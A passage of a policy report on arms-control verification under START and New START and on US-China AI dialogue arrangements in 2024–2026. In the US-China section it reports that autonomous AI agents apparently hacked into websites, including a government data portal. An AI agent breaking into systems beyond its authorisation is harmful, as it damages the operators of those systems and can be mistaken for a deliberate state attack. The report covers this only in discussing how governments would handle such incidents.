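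The procedure in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXV* (2003) was designed to let inspectors test the two objects with a neutron detector while keeping track of where they had come from. Inspectors first checked the building and could seal its other exits. They looked at the front section for ten minutes from no more than five metres away, then left while the Russian crew removed the two objects and put them on a stand. The inspectors came back and had five minutes to confirm that these were the objects they had seen on the missile. They then accompanied the stand to a spot about 50 metres from the building for the measurement.

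The distance was probably meant to keep the ten real warheads from affecting the reading, since they were still inside the building and plutonium emits neutrons. Neutron intensity falls roughly with the square of distance, so a warhead 50 metres from the detector contributes about 1/2,500 of what it would at one metre. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the inspectors' equipment as a neutron detector, a weak neutron source for calibrating it, a measuring tape, a calculator, and manuals in English and Russian.

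There was also a legal gap. START counted re-entry vehicles whether or not they were nuclear, so finding no neutrons would not rule out a re-entry vehicle. The experts closed the gap with a declaration in which Russia affirmed that it had no non-nuclear warheads on its SS-18s and planned none. Inspectors therefore relied on both the measurement and the declaration. In 2005 the U.S. State Department said Russia's use of radiation detectors was helpful in resolving some, but not all, of its concerns.

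### The Trident II: a distance of 23 centimetres

The American covers raised a similar concern. The United States held a demonstration at its Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia in February 2005, and that November it set out a procedure in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005).

The procedure used a single measurement, the distance from the top of the hard cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. On a Trident II, the re-entry vehicles stand in a ring around this motor, so it is a convenient fixed point for checking the cover's height. The benchmarks from the demonstration were 23 cm for one configuration of the missile and 24 cm for another.

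At each inspection, the inspectors chose two pairs from their team. Each pair examined the measuring device and watched American personnel take one reading. Both readings and their average had to be within three centimetres of the benchmark. If they were, the cover was sitting as it had at Kings Bay. The inspectors never handled the missile, and they could not learn anything about the design of the warheads from the distance.

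### The SS-25: cables, cords and seals

The procedure for Russia's SS-25, a road-mobile missile with one attributed warhead, was more elaborate. Russia demonstrated the missile's cover at the Vypolzovo missile base in February 2006, and both sides signed a report of the measurements. The cover was 229 cm long, with a rigid element at each end. The front element was 134 cm across and the rear one 132 cm, with an opening 87 cm wide at its narrowest.

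The rear element needed special attention because the inspectors could not see it properly once the cover was on. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007), the two sides dealt with this as follows:

- Russian escorts threaded a wire cable through every part of the rear element so that nobody could take it apart, and the inspectors sealed the ends of the cable.
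- The inspectors measured the length and the three diameters, twice each, before the crew installed the cover.
- The escorts wrapped a cord around one of the element's spokes, leaving the ends long enough to stick out of the finished cover, and the inspectors sealed the ends with two more seals.
- During the 15-minute viewing, the inspectors could see the sealed ends and so knew that the same element was inside.
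- Afterwards they examined the rear element again and checked the cable, the cord and all three seals.

The average of each pair of measurements had to be within five per cent of the figure from the demonstration. This allowed a difference of about 11 cm in length and about 4 cm in the narrow opening.

The delegations also built in a trial. The arrangement would take full effect 30 days after the first inspection under it, unless during that time the United States pursued through diplomatic channels a problem that inspectors had recorded and could not resolve on the spot.

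### What the inspectors could conclude

Inspection reports had a box for recording whether the missile carried more re-entry vehicles than the attributed number. Under all three procedures, inspectors no longer answered yes or no. If the checks succeeded, they entered an asterisk and copied in a note that the JCIC had drafted in advance. For the Trident II and the SS-25, the note stated that the number "has been indirectly confirmed".

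The wording was accurate, since the inspectors had confirmed only that a cover matched one from an earlier demonstration. If the demonstration had satisfied a country that such a cover could not hide an extra warhead, each successful inspection extended that confidence to another missile. Otherwise, more measurements would not have helped. The fixed wording also reduced the chance that an inspection team would start a new dispute by describing the same situation in its own way, though it left inspectors less freedom to record doubts.

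The commission handled some disagreements without settling the legal question. Russia had stopped American inspectors from measuring the launch canisters, the tubes that hold the missiles, on certain mobile launchers, though the United States believed the treaty gave it the right to do so. At the commission's twenty-fourth session, a coordinated statement published by the U.S. Department of Defense provided for one annual measurement "as a matter of policy and without prejudice to the U.S. legal position". This would allow inspectors to take some measurements without requiring either government to concede that it had misread the treaty.

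START expired in December 2009 with some issues still open on both sides. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for verification, said the most significant disputes had been resolved, including the one over re-entry vehicles on certain Russian missiles (Collina and Crail, 2010, *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*). She called the remaining issues minor technical matters.

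Gottemoeller was defending New START before the Senate and had reason to present START's record favourably. She also said, wrongly, that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START's provisions. In 2005 her department had stated that Russia "continues to violate" the rules on declaring new mobile launchers when they leave the factory. Moscow said that some of its concerns about American compliance "were never alleviated". The published texts do support her account of the warhead covers, because they show each side accepting extra checks on its own missiles.

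### The Bilateral Consultative Commission

New START had a simpler and cheaper inspection system than START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The Foreign Service Journal (2010) gives a maximum of 18 inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at other sites. The inspectors had a harder task, though, because New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, so each country had to specify a number for every individual missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that inspections could check this number, whereas START's inspections had checked only a maximum.

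Article XII of New START established the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) and left its powers and working rules to Part Six of the treaty's protocol. Other articles gave the BCC particular tasks. For example, either country could ask it to consider a new kind of strategic weapon, and the two countries could use it to make limited changes to the protocol without amending the treaty.

The protocol also sets a time limit for convening a session of the commission. NATO's governments cited this limit in February 2023 when they criticised Russia for refusing to meet (statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). In its first years the commission met about twice a year in Geneva, and its third and fifth sessions each lasted about two weeks. Its most detailed published texts concern telemetry and missile labelling.

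### Why telemetry mattered more under START

START required each country to hand over the telemetry from every flight test of a missile that the treaty covered, with limited exceptions. This included tapes, summaries of the tapes, data for interpreting them and a profile of the missile's acceleration. Analysts can use the acceleration profile to detect changes in mass. An engine that accelerates a 2,000 kg load at 5 m/s² will accelerate 1,800 kg at about 5.6 m/s² with the same thrust, so an analyst who sees that jump can infer that the missile has just released an object of about 200 kg.

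Weights affected START's limits directly, because a country might test a new missile with a few warheads and later load it with many more. START therefore set a minimum number of warheads to count for certain new types of missile. Under this "40-percent rule", which appears in a part of the treaty text reproduced by the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor, 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight is divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it. The missile counts as carrying at least the whole number of warheads just below the result. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kg and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 150 kg gives 480/150 = 3.2, so it would count as carrying at least three warheads. The JCIC had to decide whether the rule applied to front sections of a fundamentally new design.

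Because such calculations relied on the recordings, experts also needed to know how the other side made them. At the 2003 session, the delegations confirmed that a country could relay a missile's signal from the station that first received it to a distant one before recording it. If it did, the accompanying summary had to mention the relay and the method of marking the time on the data. Otherwise analysts might struggle to tell when each event in the flight took place. In 2005 the U.S. State Department found that Russia had failed to provide all the required material for some tests.

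### Agreement Number 1: making the recordings playable

New START kept a smaller exchange of telemetry than START. Under Article IX, the two countries would exchange telemetry by mutual agreement, in amounts they would decide themselves, and on a parity basis, meaning that each provided as much as it received.

A country can use a telemetry recording only if it can play it. Missile telemetry reaches the ground as a radio signal in a format that the missile's engineers chose for their own purposes, and their equipment converts it again before storing it. New START therefore required each country to demonstrate its recording media and playback equipment. Both had done so once by early 2012, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1*, which the two commissioners signed on 7 February that year, set the procedure for later demonstrations.

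The country providing the data had to describe how it converted its signals, from reception to recording. It had to show each type of medium it would use, with a sample recording, and run all its playback equipment while the visitors watched a display or indicator that proved the equipment was working. It also had to answer questions about playback and supply example summaries and interpretive data.

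The key requirement was that the visitors learn enough about modulation, recording formats and encoding to convert the recording back into the form the data had on board the missile before broadcast. They took the samples home so their engineers could try the whole process on their own equipment and bring any problems to the BCC before a real recording arrived.

The sample could be any data with the "characteristic features" of missile telemetry, even if it didn't come from a real flight, so a country could prove that its recordings were readable without revealing anything about a particular missile. An AI agreement that involved exchanging logs of training runs would probably need a similar step, because engineers who have never seen a company's software may understand little of its logs.

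### One launch each

The commission also decided each year how many launches the exchange would cover. The U.S. State Department's *Third Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2012) announced the first such decision, along with Agreement Number 1 and another agreement on how much telemetric information each side would provide. The department's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) reports that the heads of the two delegations signed a decision for 2013. Neither announcement gave the number of launches.

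According to The Daily Signal, an outlet founded by the Heritage Foundation, the first decision required each country to provide data on only one launch from 2011, although the treaty allowed up to five. The Daily Signal called this a bad precedent that undermined whatever value the exchange had. It expected Russia to hand over data from tests of ageing missiles and withhold data on new ones. American satellites and other sensors could not supply the missing data, because New START let countries encrypt telemetry from launches outside the exchange. As a result, it argued, the United States would gradually lose its understanding of how many warheads new Russian missiles could carry.

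Before ratification, Paula DeSutter, a former assistant secretary of state for verification, had similarly argued in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010) that the United States would know significantly less about current and future Russian missiles than it had under START.

The main reply is that New START's limits did not depend on telemetry. The treaty capped missiles, launchers, bombers and the warheads actually on deployed missiles, and throw-weight did not affect the count. Inspectors could check a missile's declared warhead number by looking at its front section. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, argued that the treaty's more focused methods would give the same high confidence in compliance as START had. The Obama administration also presented the telemetry exchange as a measure "for increased transparency", rather than as a way to check the limits, in the treaty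 papers it sent to the Senate, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts.

This reply deals with compliance but leaves much of the criticism unanswered. The Daily Signal also raised concerns about what Russia could do if it abandoned the treaty and loaded its missiles fully. An inspector who counts three warheads on a missile does not learn whether it could carry six, and a recording from one old missile would not have told American analysts much about that. But parity required the United States to release more of its own data to get more from Russia, and The Daily Signal itself insisted that telemetry from American missile-defence tests must stay out of the exchange.

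The telemetry exchange was vulnerable to political disputes because the two sides had to agree each year on how many launches it would cover. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and refused to meet in the BCC, they could not reach that agreement. That June, the United States announced that it would provide no telemetry. In a fact sheet reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it argued that the treaty did not oblige it to act alone, because the exchange covered only launches that both sides had agreed on.

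### A sign next to the hatch

New START gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, a kind of serial number. Inspectors had already used such identifiers under START. At Russia's Bershet' facility, for example, they could check containers of SS-25 first stages against photographs and a list of identifiers. According to a text published by the U.S. Department of Defense, if everything matched, inspectors would not report an ambiguity merely because the containers were unopened.

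Under New START, the identifier linked a particular missile to the number of warheads its owner had declared for it. Inspectors cannot easily read a number on the side of a missile inside its launcher, so the treaty's annex on inspections, posted online by the American nuclear security non-profit NTI, required a copy of the number on the outside. For a land-based missile, the copy could go "directly on" the launcher "or near it". For a submarine missile, the wording was only "directly on".

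A submarine's launcher is a tube inside the hull, and inspectors on deck can see only its hatch. At its sixth session, the Bilateral Consultative Commission discussed the practical problems of displaying a unique identifier there. The *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (21 November 2013) allowed the crew to attach a sign bearing the identifier to a stand or cone next to the hatch. If the crew put up a temporary structure over the launcher for the inspection, the identifier also had to be visible inside the structure.

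The annex required the copy so that inspectors could read it, and they could read it on a sign on a cone. Neither country gained anything from a literal reading of "directly on", though most people would not take those words to mean "next to". An inspector could choose a missile, read its identifying number beside the hatch and again inside the structure, and then compare the number of warheads on the front section with the number declared for that missile.

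The sign committed the host to a specific claim about which missile was in the tube. It did not prove that claim, since the host's crew had made the sign and could move it. But if the inspectors then counted five warheads on a missile declared to have four, the host could not explain the difference by claiming they had looked at the wrong missile.

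## The unresolved dispute over converted American launchers and bombers

New START allowed each country 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not in use. A country could meet this limit by scrapping launchers and bombers or by converting them so that they could no longer use the nuclear weapons the treaty covered. By the February 2018 deadline, the United States had declared that it met the limit. Russia replied that it could not confirm some of the conversions the United States had relied on to meet it. The two countries never settled the dispute in the BCC, the treaty's consultative commission.

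### What counted as conversion

Part Three of the treaty's protocol set different requirements for conversion and elimination. According to *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, an eliminated weapon had to be inoperable. A converted launcher or bomber only had to be incapable of using the missiles or nuclear arms in question, and its owner could keep it for other purposes. The owner also had to convert it in a way that let the other country confirm the result.

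These rules were much looser than START's. Under START, the United States essentially had to destroy a submarine to stop counting its launch tubes, as the Congressional Research Service explains. New START let a country convert single tubes on a submarine that still carried nuclear missiles in the others. The protocol gave three options for a tube:

- make it too short or too narrow to hold the country's smallest submarine missile;
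- remove launch equipment, such as the gas generator that ejects the missile; or
- use another method that the country had developed itself.

For bombers, a country could modify the weapons bays and external attachments, modify the devices that hold and release the weapons, or develop its own method.

The converting country had to exhibit the first converted item of each type. After each later conversion, it had to make the submarine or bomber available for inspection for 30 days. If the country used a method of its own, the other country could ask about it in the BCC and request a demonstration. But according to *New START ABA*, the converting country could use the method before that discussion ended. The Congressional Research Service likewise concluded that the other country had no right to reject a bomber conversion.

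### What the United States did

The American navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of 14 submarines, or 56 in all, which left 280. By March 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it had apparently finished nine submarines and had 20 tubes left to disable on the other five.

Most of the public detail on the method comes from *New START controversies* (2018) by Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces. From his inquiries, Podvig understood that the US Navy had removed the gas generators and bolted the tube covers shut.

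Less is known about how the B-52H bombers were converted. The Air Force announced the first conversion in September 2015 without describing the changes. Podvig had no details either, but he thought such conversions mainly involved a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the aircraft.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Air Force planned to convert 30 operational bombers, while Russia counted 41 conversions. The other 11 were probably in long-term storage. Of the 76 operational bombers, 46 kept their nuclear role, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

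### The Russian objection

Russia's Foreign Ministry set out its complaint on 27 February 2018, in a statement reported in TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*. It disputed three groups of items:

| Items | Number | Russian complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Trident II launch tubes | 56 | Russia could not confirm that they were unfit for missiles |
| B-52H bombers | 41 | Russia could not confirm that they were unfit for nuclear arms |
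| Training silos | 4 | The United States had renamed them to stop counting them |

The dispute covers 101 launchers and bombers. The United States reported exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the treaty limit, in September 2017 and in every exchange from September 2018 to September 2021, so counting even one disputed item would have put it over the limit. If all of them counted, it had 901. In 2021, Russia's Foreign Ministry publicly accused the United States of exceeding the limit by 101 units, as The Business Standard's *Russia accuses US of exceeding limits imposed by New START arms control* reported.

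Russia officially objected that it could not confirm the conversions, but according to Podvig the underlying problem was that the US Navy could reverse the conversion of the launch tubes. He argued that if the navy could unbolt a tube's cover and put back the gas generator, the tube was a non-deployed launcher and counted towards the treaty's limit of 800.

The purpose of the limit supports him. The American fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* says the limit was meant to make it harder for a country to "break out" of the treaty by quickly putting spare launchers and bombers into service. START counted eight warheads per Trident II missile, and at that count 56 restored tubes could add 448 warheads.

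However, the United States could have added warheads without reversing any conversions. Its land-based missiles carried 399 warheads, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated that they could carry 800. Loading them fully would have added almost as many warheads as restoring all the disputed tubes. Podvig also thought that the tubes made little military difference and that the dispute mattered mainly because it complicated an extension of the treaty.

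### The American reply

According to Podvig's second-hand account, the United States replied that New START did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible, and that while the treaty was in force, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes were still disabled.

The treaty's treatment of four other American submarines supports this reply. The navy had earlier converted them to carry cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. An agreed statement required the United States to exhibit each one, and then let Russian inspectors make up to six further checks over the life of the treaty to confirm that the tubes had not been converted back. The negotiators evidently accepted that some conversions could be undone and relied on repeated inspections to detect this. But those four submarines no longer carried any ballistic missiles, whereas the 56 disputed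 tubes were on submarines with up to 20 loaded tubes each. The navy already had the missiles and trained crews it would need to use the disabled tubes again.

At first Podvig thought Russia probably had a point. He argued that a right to confirm the result means little if the other country can ignore the answer. He partly changed his mind in an update on 18 April 2018, after someone directed him to the protocol's list of permitted methods, which included removing the gas generator. The United States had apparently used a listed method, but Russia could still say it had been unable to confirm the result.

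The training silos were a simpler case. New START counted a training launcher only if it was "full-scale", and the United States argued that these silos did not qualify because they could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed, but noted that the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START and should show why it no longer did. He thought a visit would be easy to arrange, since one of the bases had once offered the public a tour of its training silo.

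### Attempts at a fix

If a conversion procedure was ambiguous or failed to achieve its purpose, the protocol required the converting country to give a demonstration, but the demonstration did not have to convince anyone. Podvig believed this was how the two sides had become stuck.

The BCC had met 14 times by February 2018, but the State Department did not disclose what was discussed at its sessions in October 2016 and spring 2017. Most of what the experts proposed to each other is therefore unknown. Podvig learned that in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that they had "agreed to disagree", which would have set out their differences. But something went wrong and they did not issue it.

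START's commission had also set a legal question aside in the dispute over Russian launch canisters, but its text gave inspectors a yearly measurement. A statement that only listed the differences over the converted American tubes would have given Russian inspectors no new evidence, though it might have kept the dispute from growing.

Podvig suggested pouring concrete into the tubes, or something similar. One of his readers objected that concrete would affect a submarine's buoyancy, and Podvig replied that the navy would not have to fill the whole tube. The same reader pointed out that the tubes for one Russian submarine missile have no gas generators, so a rule based on removing gas generators would not work for both countries. Experts would have had to agree on which parts of each launcher were critical and how hard those parts had to be to replace.

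### An unclear standard or a bargaining tool

The protocol's wording explains much of the dispute. It required one country to make a launcher "incapable" and the other to be able to confirm this, but did not say how long the incapacity had to last or what would count as confirmation. The protocol was stricter about mobile launchers, for which it prescribed a full set of elimination steps and, as *New START ABA* notes, allowed no substitutes. The negotiators deliberately left room for choice in converting submarine tubes and bombers, partly to save money. Podvig understood that Russia itself had complained about the cost of START's procedures.

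Before New START took effect, American senators foresaw that demonstrating a conversion method might not convince the other side, though they were thinking of Russian conversions. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it required an annual report on whether conversion procedures had created serious ambiguities. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, the annual report had to list any method that Russia had demonstrated in the BCC but that "remains ambiguous".

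The evidence for the bargaining explanation is how Russia used the complaint. In February 2018 the Foreign Ministry said it expected a constructive search for a solution. Within about two months Vladimir Ermakov, its director for arms control, said Russia could discuss extending New START only after the United States returned to full compliance. By October the ministry was calling the American conduct "unacceptable" (Jersey Evening Post, *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty*, 2018). In February 2019 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov raised the conversions while criticising Washington for refusing to negotiate an extension, and accused it of stonewalling Russia's requests for a verifiable solution (MPR News, *Russian official*, 2019).

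In February 2021, Russia agreed to a five-year extension with the conversions still unresolved, so Ermakov's condition had evidently been negotiable. The Russian Foreign Ministry stressed that the treaty would continue "without any amendments or additions", in a statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

But Russia did not drop the complaint once it had the extension. That June, Ryabkov said Moscow would not let the problem go unnoticed, according to TASS's *Russia will not tolerate US refusal to count some delivery vehicles*. If the complaint had been only a way to get the treaty extended, he would have had little reason to keep making it, although it could still have been useful in talks on a successor. The numbers had also not changed since 2018.

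The unclear standard better explains why the dispute began, and bargaining helps explain why Russia pressed its objection harder at some times than others. Podvig, who had no stake in defending Moscow, found the objection at least partly reasonable. The United States also had an interest in leaving the question open, since reversible conversion was cheaper and kept the tubes available for later use. An AI agreement could face the same problem if it let a country disable chips instead of destroying them, because its experts would have to decide how much work re-enabling them should take.

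### How the channel closed

The American reply depended on inspections, which stopped in early 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Russia last gave notice of an inspection in the United States on 25 February that year. After that, its inspectors could not check whether the tubes were still disabled, and a satellite could hardly show whether there was a gas generator under a closed hatch.

The two countries also postponed the BCC session planned for March 2020. They later resumed meetings, and the nineteenth session, in Geneva in October 2021, appears to have been the last.

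The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022. In August Russia refused an American inspection and temporarily exempted its sites from inspection, citing the pandemic and restrictions on its inspectors' flights and visas. Russia did not mention the conversions in its published explanation, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprinted.

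Russia raised the conversions again in February 2023 as one reason for suspending its participation in New START. In a statement reposted in Seawaves' *Russia suspends START treaty*, Moscow complained that Washington had removed more than 100 weapons from the count, by renaming some and by converting others without letting Russia reliably verify the result. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC, the body that existed to discuss such disputes, and Russia promptly refused. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) argued that a return to full implementation would let Russia pursue its complaints about the conversions.

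Russia stopped sending notifications, including those about converted and eliminated weapons, on 28 February 2023, and the United States stopped on 1 June. In 2024 the United States still used the treaty's procedures to eliminate one Minuteman III missile and the first stages of four Trident IIs, according to the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*. The two countries adopted no new conversion procedures that year and held no BCC session.

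New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the duty to keep the converted weapons converted. Developments Today's *Post-Treaty Nuclear Posture Shift* reported that the American command responsible for the bombers confirmed soon afterwards that it could restore nuclear armament to all 76 B-52Hs if the President ordered it. If so, Russia was right that the bomber conversions could be reversed, though the United States had never accepted that the treaty required anything more permanent.

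## Expert contacts between the United States and China on AI, 2024–2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on artificial intelligence and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. These arrangements are much more limited than a consultative commission. The SCC's experts worked out the details of duties that the United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted, such as dismantling surplus launchers, whereas the United States and China have signed no agreement that limits AI. As of early December 2026, they also appear to have published no charter, membership list or rules of procedure for the dialogue.

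### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology exports. The delegations issued no joint text and set no date for a second round, and no second round took place under President Joe Biden.

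In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement did not address how much a machine could contribute to the decision. For example, a president who ordered a launch because software wrongly reported an attack would still have made the decision himself. The two governments did not set up a group of experts to work on such cases.

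### The dialogue and the incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first session took place that September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the bilateral economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's UDN. Economic officials therefore led both sides, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the earlier talks in Geneva.

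Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit a few days later. The two governments described these arrangements in slightly different terms, and their descriptions diverged further after the leaders met again in November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Discuss risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
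| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Human control, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent's remarks) | AI always under human control, with no reference to military decisions |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, China's state news agency, did not use that term in *Urgent* (2026), its short announcement of the agreement. The difference has no practical effect yet because neither government has attached duties to either term. If a later agreement limited "super intelligence", experts would have to establish whether the term covered all AI or only the most capable systems.

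Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu suggested that an incident might mean a stolen model, a hack carried out with AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would sit at each end of the channel. The answers depend on each other, because different people would learn of each event first. A company would probably discover the theft of its model, while a financial regulator could better explain a crash.

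The same article cites a case that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

An official could use the channel to deny that the government had ordered the intrusion, but an attacker would also deny it. Engineers could make the denial more believable by sharing records of the agents' instructions and actions, though those records might also show how the agents had broken in. With the SA-5 radar, American officials had to complain about suspicious Soviet conduct without revealing how they had detected it. A government using the AI channel might have to explain its own side's conduct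 without revealing hacking methods that the other government could use.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

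The Chinese account of the meeting was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to address AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* was published after the summit.

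The claim that Trump and Xi reached an agreement on military AI rests on Bessent's remarks. He told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

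Trump and Xi probably discussed limits of some kind, but Trump's reported remarks do not confirm the rule that Bessent described. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), and he told Fox News that both men wanted moderate safety regulations. CNA reported that he had also just told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

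Bessent also gave two versions of the rule in one sentence. The first covered "any military decisions", which could include a program's choice of route for a fuel convoy. The second covered only "major military actions", so it might allow a drone in a small operation to choose and attack a target by itself. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

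### Whether the experts have met

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

UDN later reported that the next session would take place on 27 November and that the two teams had been preparing the agenda, participants and topics through the trade mechanism, in person and online. No other outlet appears to have given that date. Neither government appears to have announced that the session took place, so there is no public list of experts who attended. The teams may have met without announcing it or postponed the meeting.

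By contrast, the two countries' new Board of Trade began work in the week of the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China's commerce ministry published the result the next day, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reported. The agriculture group announced no specific agreements. Its task was simpler, because both countries already have detailed rules on farm imports and officials who administer them.

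Relations over AI worsened during the same weeks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. On 1 December China's commerce ministry objected to these rules, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). It also objected to sanctions that the Treasury, whose secretary was leading the dialogue, had imposed on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

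### Which institutions could supply experts

Bessent and He would have to borrow technical experts from other parts of their governments. The obvious American source is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department that tests AI models and works on standards for them. The department created it in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff have tested Chinese models as well as American ones, because Chinese developers have released many of theirs for anyone to download.

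Other agencies have strong claims to take part. The Energy Department's laboratories employ the nuclear-weapons scientists who can judge whether a model's answers about bomb design are dangerous. The National Security Agency knows more than CAISI about computer attacks, and the Pentagon would insist on speaking for military systems. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose policies were causing friction with the Treasury. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he was frustrated by the department's delays in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not really know whom it could talk to.

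China also divides authority over AI among several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and its technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy. The Ministry of Commerce speaks for the trade mechanism that hosts the dialogue.

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The network includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its researchers could compare testing methods with researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but they have no authority to make commitments for Chinese ministries.

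The Asia Society, an American organisation that works on relations with Asia, argues that neither country has one institution with clear authority over AI. This would slow down even a modest working group. CAISI and Chinese researchers might, for example, agree on how to test whether a model can break into computer networks. The National Security Agency might then object that the test revealed too much about American methods, and a Chinese ministry that had sent nobody to the meetings might refuse to apply it. The experts would then have to start again with different people.

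The SCC's American advisers also came from several agencies, but they worked under one commissioner who had presidential instructions. The dialogue could work the same way, without either country creating a single AI authority, if Bessent and He could instruct experts from other departments and those departments complied. Their public roles in the dialogue do not show that either man has this power.

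### Proposals for an expert group

The most detailed proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation. In November 2026, before the expected session, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommended a standing body with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
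- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- establishing procedures for notifying the other side of an incident; and
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which would start work in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover civilian and military matters. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world, such as autonomous vehicles, to adapted versions of existing defence channels.

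Under this plan, experts could draft the definition of an incident that the September agreement lacks, then specify how soon a country must report one and what the report must contain. Their review of past incidents would resemble the SCC's work on ambiguous situations. If experts found that the definition had missed an incident, the subgroup could revise the text before the next one. But Godek and Elmgren propose a forum for discussing AI risks and incidents and do not propose limits on AI, so the experts would have no say in which models a country may build.

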